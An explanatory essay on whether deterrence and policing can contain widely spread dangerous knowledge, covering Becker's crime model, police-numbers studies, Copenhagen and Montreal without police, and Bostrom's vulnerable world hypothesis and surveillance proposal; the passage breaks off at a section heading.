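# When many people know how to do great harm: what deterrence and policing can and cannot prevent

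## The case for policing acts instead of knowledge

Dangerous knowledge is information that helps a person do serious harm, such as how a poison kills, how an explosive works, or how to break into a computer network. A government can try to stop such knowledge from spreading, or it can let it spread and pursue the people who misuse it. Liberal democracies have mostly done the latter, with exceptions for military secrets and a few other fields. That policy is in dispute again because biotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI) may let individuals do harm on a scale that once took a state. Writers on security call a risk from the spread of true information an *information hazard*. Here they worry most about *decentralised actors*, individuals and small groups acting without a state, a large organisation or a common leadership that anyone could hold to account.

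### The argument

Nearly every adult knows several ways to kill someone and has the means in the kitchen or the garage, yet very few ever do it. Ignorance plainly does not explain this restraint, so a society can apparently live with widespread knowledge of how to do harm as long as it punishes the harm. Taking the knowledge away would burden everyone in order to hinder the few who would misuse it.

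John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of this case in *On Liberty* (1859), when he discussed the sale of poisons. He wrote that the power to prevent crime is far more open to abuse than the power to punish it, because officials could fairly describe almost any freedom as making some crime easier. Poisons have innocent uses, so restricting their sale to stop murderers also restricts every other buyer. Mill did accept some prevention. He would let an official or a bystander stop a person "evidently preparing to commit a crime", and he would have sellers record the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose, so that people could still buy poison but not anonymously. He rejected requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because that would make poison expensive for honest buyers and sometimes impossible to get.

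In 1927 Louis Brandeis, a justice of the US Supreme Court, applied similar reasoning to speech. He wrote in *Whitney v. California*, which Milestone Documents reprints, that the ordinary deterrents to crime among free men are "education and punishment for violations of the law". Brandeis was defending free speech and assembly in general, and instructions for committing a crime are a harder case. According to Princeton CITP's *Recommended Reading*, the law professor Eugene Volokh concluded that the law should generally allow such instructions, with narrow exceptions. One exception covers telling a few people whom the speaker knows to be likely to use the information for a crime. American law on explosives has an exception of this sort, which depends on what the teacher knows about the pupil's plans. An appeals court recently upheld it in a ruling that The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) excerpts.

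The same principle now appears in debates about AI. The venture-capital firm a16z, which invests in AI start-ups and so has an interest in the outcome, argues that the law doesn't dictate how to build a computer but does forbid using one to hurt someone. Even so, the firm evidently does not expect punishment alone to be enough. Its *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* puts catastrophic cyber and weapons risks under a separate heading from "Punish harmful uses of AI", and for those risks it asks for government testing of what AI models can do.

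Two computer scientists, Kapoor and Narayanan, make a more careful version of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They object that restrictions on a technology burden people who have harmed nobody, and that such restrictions are brittle because they depend on a single *choke point*, a scarce material, machine or service, such as enriched uranium, that an attacker needs and few suppliers control. They think AI has no such choke point, partly because *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, trail the best closed models by only a few months. They would instead put the effort into resilience, which means making attacks fail or do less damage, through measures such as repairing software and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Toner reaches a similar conclusion in *Nonproliferation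 is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, while granting that misuse of AI could one day kill thousands or millions of people. She argues that strict control of access would be ineffective and would damage freedom.

Experience with official secrecy gives the argument some support. A task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon, examined military classification. Its members included Edward Teller, a leading developer of the hydrogen bomb. The task force guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for about five years on average, and it warned against counting on more than one year for anything vital, since others rediscover it or obtain it covertly. Classification also slowed America's own research. The members noted that the US lead in microwave electronics and computing grew greatly after the government decided in 1946 to release its wartime work in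 those fields. They thought the Pentagon could cut the volume of classified technical information by perhaps 90% and protect the rest better as a result. They still wanted secrecy for detailed drawings, special manufacturing techniques, and weaknesses that nobody had yet repaired.

They wrote that secrecy works far better "against restrained friends or against incompetents", and that neither group poses a serious threat. That was a fair judgement when the adversary was the Soviet Union. But when the worry is an angry amateur, secrecy may be well worth having even if it stops only incompetents.

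The financial cost of secrecy is harder to measure. Price (2018), in *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President*, quotes the Information Security Oversight Office's estimate that classification cost the US government over $18.39 billion a year, and FCW's *Why it's time for a major tech overhaul of the classification system* (2018) adds that spending had almost doubled since 2009. The office has since lost confidence in such figures. Its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) says that agencies reported $1.5 billion for security-clearance investigations in 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024, and that the office could not tell whether spending had changed or only the way agencies recorded it. Secrecy is expensive, but nobody has a reliable estimate of its cost to compare with the attacks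 it may have prevented.

### Why people refrain

The weak point of the argument is that deterrence is only one reason why so few people do great harm. Some people who know how to kill may have no wish to, and others may be stopped by conscience. Fear of prison holds some people back, others don't want to do the work, and a few would go ahead if they had the skill or the material. Police and courts create the fear of prison. They also help keep material scarce wherever the law restricts it, and may shape conscience over generations, but they have little effect on the other reasons.

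People who do not attack anyone fall into three groups: the *unwilling*, who would not attack even if it were easy and safe; the *deterred*, who would attack if they did not expect punishment or failure; and the *unable*, who lack the skill, the material or the patience. These groups look alike from outside, but they can behave differently when a method of attack gets easier. Suppose two countries each have a hundred would-be attackers and no attacks. In the first, fear of the police stops them, and in the second, they cannot make the weapon. If somebody then publishes a simple method, the first country may still have no attacks, but the second will probably have some.

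Criminologists have tried to measure part of this. In *Identifying "Deterrable" Offenders*, Pogarsky (2002) asked 412 university students whether they would drive home after drinking in a hypothetical situation, and used their answers to estimate who responds to the certainty and severity of punishment. About 62% were deterrable. The other 38% seemed unresponsive to the threat, and included both "acute conformists", who had the least history of drunk driving, and "incorrigibles", who had the most. In *Examining the stability and predictors of deterrability across multiple offense types*, Bouffard, Exum and Niebuhr (2018) sorted 428 convicted felons in the same way for drunk driving, assault and robbery, to see whether each person fell into the same group every time. Pogarsky's percentages cannot be applied to mass murder, because drunk driving tempts many ordinary people, while those unwilling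 to commit mass murder must be an overwhelming majority. But his results still suggest that people who obey the law do not necessarily do so out of fear. Tyler (2024) reviews a much larger literature in *Perceptual Deterrence* and finds that people's belief in the legitimacy of the law influences compliance more than the threat of punishment does.

Tyler also concludes that traditional deterrence is a poor way to end terrorism, though he describes the research behind this conclusion as not well developed. Some people, the *undeterrable few*, would carry out an attack even if they were certain that the police would catch or kill them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls those among them who would destroy civilisation the "apocalyptic residual".

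Few attacks now use the most destructive methods, and much of the reason may be that the people willing to use them can't. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes the average American mass shooter as a lone man in his mid-thirties with no particular expertise or resources. The people who could make a biological weapon are mostly a different group, with years of training. Some of their skill is *tacit knowledge*, which people learn by practice and from one another and which is hard to write down, so a leaked document would not convey it. If the willing and the able are largely separate groups, a tool that narrows the gap between them would remove much of the present safety, even if the law and the police stayed the same.

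### Four kinds of measure

The phrase "law, surveillance and punishment" combines measures that work at different moments. *Deterrence by punishment* discourages an act by threatening arrest and a penalty afterwards. *Deterrence by denial* discourages it by making success unlikely. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, gives the example of a driver who fits security devices and leaves no valuables in the car, which sends the thief to an easier target. *Deterrence through Inflicting Costs* observes that the two overlap in practice. A camera in a car park is an example of both.

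Each of these needs a person who weighs the consequences, but *preventive policing* does not. It means finding and stopping people while they prepare a crime, so it can stop a suicidal attacker whom no punishment would deter. But the police need visible signs that someone is, in Mill's phrase, "evidently preparing" a crime, and some preparations look just like gardening or ordinary laboratory work. *Information control* acts earlier than any of these, by keeping knowledge from spreading. It includes classification, export rules, withholding publication and leaving data out of an AI model's training. It affects people the police have never heard of, but also every honest person who could have used the knowledge.

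### Counting successful attacks

A simple product keeps these effects apart:

Successful attacks per year = N × i × t × c × (1 − s)

| Factor | Meaning | What mainly acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of people who have the knowledge | Information control |
| i | Share of them who want to do the harm | Upbringing, conscience, grievances; the police hardly at all |
| t | Share of those who try in a given year | Both kinds of deterrence; the effort an attempt takes |
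| c | Chance that an attempt is technically sound | Choke points, tacit knowledge, control of the finer details |
| s | Chance that someone or something stops the attempt | Preventive policing, guards and other defences |

Risk models for AI misuse have the same structure. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) follows a cyberattack through six steps, from the number of potential attackers and their attempts per year, through the chance of success at each stage, to the economic damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) combines the number of attackers, each attacker's attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per attack.

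An example with invented numbers shows how attacks increase as knowledge spreads. Suppose ten million people know a method and one in 100,000 of them, or a hundred people, want to use it. If 5% of those try in a given year, there are five attempts. If one attempt in five is technically sound and the police stop half of the sound ones, one attack succeeds every two years on average. If a hundred million people know the method and nothing else changes, five attacks succeed every year. To get back to the old rate, the police would have to stop 95% of sound attempts instead of 50%. That would be hard for any police force, so defenders of open knowledge cannot assume that enforcement will keep pace.

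The assumption that everything else stays the same is also doubtful. Specialists who learn a method during long training may have different intentions from members of the public who can look it up, so i may change when N does. An easier method raises c and may also raise t, because people attempt what looks feasible. If both double in the example, successes quadruple. Better defences can reduce successes by raising s and also lower t by persuading some attackers not to try. Openness may help defenders too. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools for finding software flaws have been freely available for years, and that defenders use them routinely.

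Much depends on whether a model allows for such links. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) considers novices who try to make a dangerous pathogen with the help of an AI assistant. It assumes that the number of attempts per year is fixed and that the assistant affects the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. This simplifies the calculation but leaves out people who try only because the assistant made the project look possible. Murray and colleagues let all four of their factors vary when they estimated *uplift*, the increase in a person's ability to do harm that a tool provides. Across nine kinds of cyberattack, all four factors contributed to the rise in risk and none dominated. They took their inputs from human experts and from language models playing the part of experts, and they advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. Trying again also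 takes a hacker little effort, so the number of attempts may respond more readily to such a tool in hacking than in laboratory work. Still, assuming a fixed number of attempts looks less safe than letting it vary.

The product counts successful attacks but not the harm each one does. A country can keep functioning despite some murders every year, so for harms of that size the police need only keep the number low. A low number is not enough if one success could kill millions. At an average of one success per century (0.01 a year), the chance of getting through a hundred years without any is about 37%, if attacks occur independently of one another. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) models a world in which thousands or millions of people could each end civilisation, and finds a median survival time of decades to centuries, even with optimistic assumptions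 about human psychology. Those assumptions stand in for i and t, which nobody has measured for such an act, so the result is better read as an illustration of how hard long-term survival becomes when so many people have this ability than as a forecast. The case for policing acts therefore has to be made separately for poisons, pathogens and computer code, and each time it depends on how much harm one failure does and how many failures a society can bear.

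## Ordinary crime and the threat of punishment

The argument for policing acts and leaving knowledge alone is strongest for robbery, theft and assault. Nobody needs instructions to snatch a bag or hit someone with a bottle, so secrecy would not prevent these crimes. If they are rarer than they could be, the reason must be what people want or what they expect to happen to them if they try. Economists and criminologists have tried for decades to measure how much the expectation of punishment contributes.

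### Becker's model

The usual starting point is a model by the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that offenders choose much as other people do, and commit a crime when it promises them more than an honest use of the same time. A person offends if

pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y) > the value of staying honest

Here p is the probability of conviction and f is the punishment, converted into money. Y is the gain from the crime, including any thrill or satisfaction as well as money. U is the person's utility function, which measures how much a given amount of money matters to him.

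Suppose a burglary would bring a man $1,000, a conviction would cost him the equivalent of $5,000, and his chance of conviction is 10%. Assume for simplicity that every dollar matters equally to him. The burglary is then worth 0.1 × (−$4,000) + 0.9 × $1,000 = $500. If he could earn $300 honestly in the same time, he chooses the burglary. At a 15% chance of conviction, the burglary is worth only $250, so he chooses the honest work. Raising the penalty to $7,500 while leaving the chance at 10% has the same effect.

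The certainty and severity of punishment are interchangeable only if an offender is indifferent to risk. A 10% chance of losing $5,000 and a 20% chance of losing $2,500 both cost $500 on average, but a cautious offender fears the rarer, heavier penalty more, while one who likes risk prefers it because he is more likely to escape. Judges had long held that certainty matters more than severity, and early statistical work on seven American felonies mostly supported this, so Becker inferred that offenders on the whole like risk. Other possible explanations are that many offenders don't know what the sentence is, or care little about distant years in prison. In either case, a longer sentence would add little to the punishment as they perceive it.

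Becker also asked how much crime a society should put up with, since police, courts and prisons cost money. He had the state minimise a total loss:

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO

Becker's calculation adds up the net damage from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them. For each dollar a punishment costs the offender, a fine costs society about nothing and prison costs it more than a dollar. A state could cut offences "almost at will" by making conviction nearly certain and the penalty larger than the gain, but the expense might exceed the benefit. The best number of offences is therefore usually above zero, and it falls as the damage from each one rises. Becker found that American practice roughly fitted this, with higher conviction rates and longer prison terms for the more serious felonies. The calculation assumes that offenders respond to the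 chance of conviction and the size of the penalty.

### Certainty, severity and police numbers

Later research has mostly supported the judges. Nagin (2013) found in *Deterrence* that studies of changes in police numbers or deployment consistently show a deterrent effect, whereas lengthening sentences that are already long has a modest effect at most. He considered the studies of capital punishment uninformative either way. In a later essay, also titled *Deterrence*, Nagin narrowed the claim to say that the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of the punishment that follows. Tyler ranks the speed of punishment below certainty and above severity, and adds that people's estimates of the risk often but not always shape their behaviour. The greater effect of certainty also makes sense in Becker's terms, because a burglar who feels sure of escaping has little reason to care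 whether the sentence would be two years or ten.

Crime statistics can easily mislead about deterrence. After Norway raised its penalties for sexual offences in 1927, the average number recorded each year rose from 136 in the five years before to 229 in the five years after. The Norwegian jurist Johannes Andenaes, who gives these figures, argued in *General Prevention* (1952) that the public debate had led more people to report offences, and perhaps the police to investigate them harder. His evidence was that most of the increase was in the types of case that had often gone unreported.

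The effect of police numbers on crime is hard to measure because cities may hire officers when crime is rising, so a simple comparison can make the police look useless or even harmful. Official counts of officers also contain errors, which hide part of any real effect. *Police Force Size and Civilian Race* (Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) addressed both problems using data on 242 large American cities from 1981 to 2018. One method corrected for the errors by comparing the FBI's count of officers with a separate Census Bureau count. The other used federal grants for hiring police, whose timing had little to do with local crime once the researchers accounted for other differences between cities.

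The two methods gave similar answers. Every 10 to 17 additional officers prevented about one homicide a year, at a cost of $1.6 million to $2.7 million per life saved. Each officer also prevented roughly 18 to 24 serious crimes of all kinds, most of them much less grave than homicide. Arrests for serious crimes fell as forces grew, so Chalfin and colleagues concluded that the extra officers worked mainly by deterring people rather than by locking more of them up. That seems right, although the deterrence may not work quite as Becker described. The share of homicides in which the police identified a suspect did not measurably change. Officers on the street may deter people who expect to be interrupted, which is deterrence by denial, as well as people who fear that a court will punish them later.

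Each new officer also made 7 to 22 additional arrests for minor matters such as drinking offences and drug possession, and these fell disproportionately on Black residents. Using another study's estimate of how often arrests involve force, Chalfin and colleagues calculated that preventing one homicide this way would also bring 7 to 10 incidents in which police used force. Mill's worry about the burden of prevention evidently applies to ordinary patrols as well as to controls on knowledge.

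### Copenhagen, 1944

These results cover only modest differences in the size of police forces, so they cannot show what would happen with no police at all. The evidence on that comes from a few historical episodes in which places lost their police. The longest began on 19 September 1944, when the German occupiers dissolved the Danish police. According to the National Museum of Denmark, they saw the police as a potential military threat. The Germans deported about 2,000 officers, and most of the others went into hiding. Copenhagen, a city of about a million people, had no regular police until the German surrender the following May.

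Jørgen Trolle, who ran the city's state prosecution office, published *Syv Maaneder uden Politi* ("Seven Months without Police") as soon as the war ended (Trolle, 1945). The book describes how citizens at first caught thieves themselves and beat them or doused them with water. In late October the city set up a watch corps of untrained, unarmed men, which started with about thirty on duty at a time and eventually had around a thousand members. They could arrest people caught in the act but could not investigate. The table combines Trolle's figures with Andenaes's summary of his book.

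| Offence | Before | After the police had gone |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 10 in 1939; 116 in 1943 | About 100 in November 1944; 114 in the last two weeks of December |
| Theft, by number of insurance claims | The 1943 level | Three times that level at first, about double within a month |
| Theft, by value of claims | 35–50% of premiums | Three to six times premiums |
| Ration coupons reported lost | The level before 19 September | Six times that level |
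| Sexual assault | No comparable figure | Very few hospital admissions throughout |
| Fraud and embezzlement | No figure | No notable rise |

The pattern makes sense if fear of detection had been preventing much of the crime. A robber is usually a stranger to his victim, so without detectives he is nearly safe, whereas an embezzler's employer generally knows who he is, and the courts were still sitting. The ration coupons are perhaps the most telling case, because the people who falsely reported a loss to get a second set can't all have been hardened criminals. Before September they had faced a fine of roughly the coupons' black-market value. The authorities eventually restored the fine without any police, by withholding new coupons until the applicant had paid.

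Danish courts also passed much heavier sentences on the few offenders who came before them, but robbery went on rising into the winter. Trolle concluded that a mild penalty with a good chance of detection restrains criminals better than a harsh penalty with hardly any chance of it.

That chance had been low even before the Germans acted. In 1943 the Copenhagen police solved only 13 of the 116 robberies, or about 11%. But robbers tend to rob again. At that rate, the police have roughly a 70% chance of solving at least one of ten robberies by the same man, if the cases are independent. A modest detection rate can thus be a serious threat to someone who makes a living from crime, but it is much less of a threat to someone who plans a single act.

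These figures are rough. The police had counted crimes, and afterwards nobody counted them properly. Some citizens invented thefts to defraud their insurers. Others did not report crimes because they refused to go to the Germans, thought it pointless, or had been told by the robbers that they would be shot. Trolle guessed that the true number of thefts was at least double the number reported to the occupied police headquarters. Political and ordinary crime were also hard to separate, since the resistance stole cars and petrol, ordinary thieves claimed to belong to it, and some Danes in German service robbed people too. There was about one killing a day in December, but most were political, so they show very little about ordinary murder.

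The war itself also drove crime up. Robbery in Copenhagen had already increased more than elevenfold between 1939 and 1943, when the police were still at work. The historian Sofie Lene Bak finds that crime across Denmark rose far more steeply in this war than in the First World War, in all age groups, and settled at a higher level afterwards. So the loss of the police can't explain the whole difference between 1939 and late 1944. But theft claims jumped immediately after 19 September, which a gradual wartime trend does not explain.

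Most people in Copenhagen did not start robbing one another. Trolle was struck by how quickly everyone got used to the situation. People went out in the evening and joked on the way home from a bridge party that the robbers would now get their winnings. Andenaes warned against taking much comfort from this, because seven months is a short time. He thought that punishment also strengthens moral inhibitions and forms habits, and that the full effect of abandoning it might take a generation or more to appear.

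### Montreal, 1969

Montreal's police and firefighters went on strike on 7 October 1969, leaving the city without its police for less than a day. Time's *City Without Cops* reports that the first bank robbery took place by 11:20 that morning. Shops began closing by noon. In the evening, taxi drivers led a crowd of several hundred against the garage of a limousine company that had the exclusive right to serve the airport. Rioters burned buses, then looted shops and hotels in the city centre. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Murray Hill Riot (Montreal's Night of Terror)* reports that one police officer was killed, about 30 people were injured and some $2 million of damage was done over roughly 16 hours, before the army restored order. *Police Strike in Montreal* (1969), published two days later in the New Zealand newspaper the Press, reported two deaths, but early accounts of such events can be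 unreliable.

Order in Montreal collapsed quickly, but the case doesn't measure how much crime the police had been preventing, because nobody has a crime rate for those 16 hours to compare with a normal Tuesday. The absence of firefighters made arson more damaging, the taxi drivers had a long-standing grievance, and the city was already experiencing bombings and unrest. The drivers' attack suggests that the police had been holding back an organised group with a particular enemy, as well as individual thieves. Copenhagen, with worse provocations and more guns, had no comparable riot on its first day without police. When police are absent, whatever conflicts a city already has seem to break out, and these differ from place to place.

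### Killers whom punishment does not stop

Deterrence leaves a good deal of crime even where police are active. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime counted about 458,000 intentional killings worldwide in 2021, or 5.8 per 100,000 people (*Global Study on Homicide*, 2023). More police would reduce that number without bringing it near zero. The average city in the study by Chalfin and colleagues, weighted by population, had 244 homicides a year. They estimate that 170 extra officers would prevent 10 to 17 of them.

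Some of the remaining killers are in a rage and don't calculate. Andenaes expected the size of the penalty to matter more for crimes that people plan carefully, such as smuggling or tax evasion, than for crimes of passion. But people who plan carefully don't always fear punishment. A man who intends to die during his attack loses almost nothing more if the state catches him, so for him U(Y − f) is practically equal to U(Y), and the result of Becker's inequality is the same whatever the probability of capture, p.

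Many public mass shooters seem to be in this position. The Violence Project, Jillian Peterson and James Densley's database of American mass shooters since 1966, classes about 30% of them as suicidal before the shooting and another 39% as suicidal during it. These judgements rest partly on evidence gathered afterwards, and someone who wants to die may still care about some consequences. Even so, the threat of a longer sentence would probably not have deterred most of them.

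Other measures can still work on them. Locked doors and guards lower the chance of success, which may matter a great deal to someone who cares only about succeeding. Police may also be able to learn of an attack in advance, since nearly half of the shooters in the database told somebody about their plans. The threat of punishment may also deter people from helping an attacker. Andenaes accepted that the threat of prison may not deter a committed political offender, but doubted that this holds for the mass of people the offender hopes to recruit. A plot that needs several helpers is therefore easier to deter than one that a lone gunman can carry out.

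Societies tolerate these failures because each one harms few people. Most homicides have one victim, and even the deadliest shooting by a lone American gunman, in Las Vegas in 2017, killed about 60. A measure that prevents a tenth of the killings therefore saves about a tenth of the lives, which makes it worth having. Frequent small failures also let a government correct its mistakes. A city that hires too few officers will probably see the result within a few years and can then hire more.

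## The thought experiment of an easily made nuclear bomb

A city that hires too few police officers can learn from the crimes that follow, unless the first crime destroys the city. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if one person could destroy a city with ordinary materials. He concluded that threats of punishment would fail and governments would have to watch nearly everyone nearly all the time.

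### The story

Bostrom starts from a real event. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. He calls this scenario "easy nukes".

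In the story, secrecy fails first, because Szilard can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which spreads the secret. Even if President Roosevelt banned nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories, the dismissed students and professors would wonder what the danger was, and some would work it out. One might tell a colleague to impress him, or publish the secret in protest at the ban, and physicists abroad would discover it for themselves. Controlling materials also fails, because glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, several cities are destroyed, people flee the rest, and the authorities execute anyone they find with forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can assemble one any more.

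Nobody knew in 1933 that nuclear bombs would be hard to make. Bomb material is scarce by nature rather than because of government policy, and the next discovery may not have a similar obstacle. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

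### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technological development continues, humanity will eventually acquire capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it has sufficiently left the *semi-anarchic default condition*. Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity.

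The semi-anarchic default condition is Bostrom's name for the way the world is now. It has three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99% of the population strongly oppose.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
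- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states pursue money, power or comfort, and a few people, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom is unsure whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He describes several ways it could be true. For example, states might gain a decisive advantage by striking first, or billions of people might each do a little damage, as with greenhouse gases. Easy nukes are an example of a *Type-1 vulnerability*, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely.

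How easy the technology has to be depends on how much harm one attack does, as three of Bostrom's scenarios show.

| Scenario | Effort needed | Harm from one attack | Type-1 vulnerability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy nukes | One unskilled person, one afternoon | A city | Yes |
| Moderately easy nukes | Five semi-skilled people, one year | A blast of a few kilotons | Perhaps not |
| Moderately easy "bio-doom" | Five semi-skilled people, one year | Billions of deaths | Yes |

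If nuclear bombs were very easy to make, a single attacker still couldn't devastate civilisation, because carrying bombs to hundreds of cities unnoticed would be very hard. But hundreds of people who had never met could each destroy one city. In the bio-doom scenario, civilisation would survive only if every team that attempted an attack failed, and Bostrom expects it would probably be gone within a few years.

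### Why catching every culprit is not enough

Bostrom suggests that the apocalyptic residual may well include more than one in every million people, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If each of them destroyed a city and the police then arrested them all, 8,000 cities would still be gone. Even certain arrest would not deter someone who needs to succeed only once and accepts death or prison as the result.

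The threat of punishment would presumably still deter many of the extortionists on Bostrom's list of possible attackers, and many of the people who just want to see what happens. The rest would have to be stopped before they attacked.

A simple example illustrates how reliable policing would have to be. Its numbers are invented, apart from Bostrom's one in a million. Suppose that one in a thousand of the 8,000 people tries each year, which makes eight attempts, and that every attempt succeeds unless the police stop it.

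| Share of attempts stopped | Successes per year | Chance of at least one in 30 years | Median wait for the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | Practically 100% | About two months |
| 99% | 0.08 | 91% | 9 years |
| 99.9% | 0.008 | 21% | 87 years |
| 99.99% | 0.0008 | 2% | About 870 years |

The third column is 1 − e^(−30r), where r is the number of successes per year, and the last column is roughly 0.7/r, an approximation Sotos derives. He calculates that for a civilisation to have a median survival of a thousand years, there can be no more than about 0.0007 successes a year. With eight attempts a year, the police would have to stop slightly more than 99.99% of them.

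Whether stopping 99% of attacks is good enough depends on how much harm the other 1% do. If each successful attack killed a thousand people, an average of 80 people would die each year worldwide, far fewer than the 458,000 victims of homicide in 2021. If each successful attack killed billions, police who stopped 99% of attacks would probably still fail to prevent a catastrophe within a generation.

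Bostrom also doubts that changing people's motives would help much. He suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk from Type-1 technologies by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would need to devastate civilisation. It could take one attacker who can kill everyone, or many who can each kill a million people. He treats each tenfold range in the number of attackers needed as roughly equally likely.

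Suppose the number of attackers needed to cause a disaster is between 1 and 10,000,000, with each order of magnitude equally likely. The chance that 8,000 attackers are enough is then log 8,000 ÷ log 10,000,000, or 55.8%. For 4,000 attackers it is 51.5%, a relative reduction of only about 8%. The reduction is small because halving the number of remaining attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 averts disaster only if the number needed lies between those two figures.

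But this reasoning assumes that everyone in the residual attacks and succeeds. If attempts are rare and the police stop nearly all of them, halving the residual does far more good. In the row of the table where the police stop 99.9%, it would lower the 30-year risk from 21% to 11%. Bostrom's low figure therefore applies to a world without effective policing. Efforts to change motives look much more useful alongside good policing than as a replacement for it.

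### How many people would do it

The figure of one in a million is a guess. Bostrom infers it from the variety of human character, since for almost any self-defeating act there is somebody who will commit it. He adds that the first attack would give everyone the idea, so the number might then grow.

*Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) uses the same reasoning but makes a weaker claim. It says that among 8 billion people, "at least a handful" will almost certainly decide to exterminate humanity. If a handful means eight people and one in a thousand of them tries each year, the chance of an attempt within 30 years is 21% with no policing at all. The risk is the same with 8,000 such people if the police stop 99.9% of their attempts. Choosing the lower of two reasonable-sounding guesses therefore reduces the estimated risk as much as the most intrusive policing anyone has proposed.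 The guesses don't strictly conflict, since Bostrom's covers people who would destroy a city and a handful is only a minimum. Still, figures like these can't establish how much surveillance the world would need.

The number also depends on what the attackers want. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* distinguishes four aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) points out that most terrorists want none of these. The Irish Republican Army wanted Northern Ireland and the Islamic State wanted to rule the Middle East, and both aims require living people to govern. Torres's candidates include believers who think the world must be destroyed to be saved, ecological extremists, and people like school shooters who want to kill as many others as possible before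 they die. Another candidate is the strict negative utilitarian, who holds that the only moral aim is to reduce suffering and might conclude that everyone should be killed to end it. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has adopted this view.

People are safer when making a weapon requires a group. A lone attacker can have any private delusion, but Kallenborn and Ackerman argue that the members of a group usually need a shared ideology, and few ideologies call for the end of the world. If a weapon takes five people a year to make, the number of capable and willing teams may be very small even if thousands of individuals are willing. A tool that let one person do the work of five would remove this protection. Bostrom's "moderately easy" scenarios have the protection, but his "very easy" one does not.

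Attempts to calculate how long humanity would survive have had to assume the most important number, the chance that any one person attacks. Sotos describes a 2013 model by Cooper with ten billion people, each of whom has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing a disease that kills about half of humanity. Cooper found that humanity would last 8,000 years on average. But those assumptions imply about a thousand releases in the first year, so humanity must spend nearly all of the 8,000 years as a small remnant with few attackers.

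*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) applies Sotos's own model to people with relevant skills, counting about 180,000 who were named as authors on five or more scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ended civilisation, civilisation's median survival time would be 3.8 years. If only 2,755 organisations had the necessary resources, the median would be 251 years. Civilisation has already lasted longer than 3.8 years, which suggests that most of those people could not make such a plague, or that far fewer than one in a million would do so each year.

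People could also cause a catastrophe by accident. Torres imagines 500 people who each have a 1% chance per decade of setting off a doomsday device by mistake. The chance that at least one of them does so within a decade is over 99%. Punishment or better intentions would do little to reduce this risk, because the 500 already have every reason to be careful.

### Watching everyone

Bostrom rejects secrecy, deterrence and persuasion as general solutions, then sketches a scheme for preventive policing that he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to a computer network, and AI software interprets the wearer's hand movements and identifies nearby objects. When something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the video and can ask the wearer to explain, or send a drone or a police unit. Software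 blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide names and faces until an investigation needs them. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how governments could use such a system.

Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about US$140 per person per year, the world could monitor everyone for less than 1% of its output. Monitoring 8 billion people at that price would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, though he thinks the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

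Whether the scheme works depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether they differ from innocent activity. Bostrom thinks a state could handle a considerable share of Type-1 vulnerabilities by making full use of existing technology. Officers would have plenty of time to stop a five-person team that needs a year to prepare. But the scheme might not stop the easy nukes in his story. If someone can assemble a bomb in a few minutes from objects found in every kitchen, the police may arrive too late even if the software recognises the activity immediately.

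The system would also have to cover every country, because a pathogen released in one could kill people in all of them. This is partly why Bostrom also wants stronger global governance. He notes that a single dominant superpower could in theory satisfy the hypothesis by imposing the system on everyone else, whether or not that would be desirable.

He argues against waiting until the danger is obvious. A laboratory might publish a discovery one week and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to kill millions, but a surveillance network takes years to build. He therefore considers building the system early and leaving most of it switched off.

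### Eight million suspects

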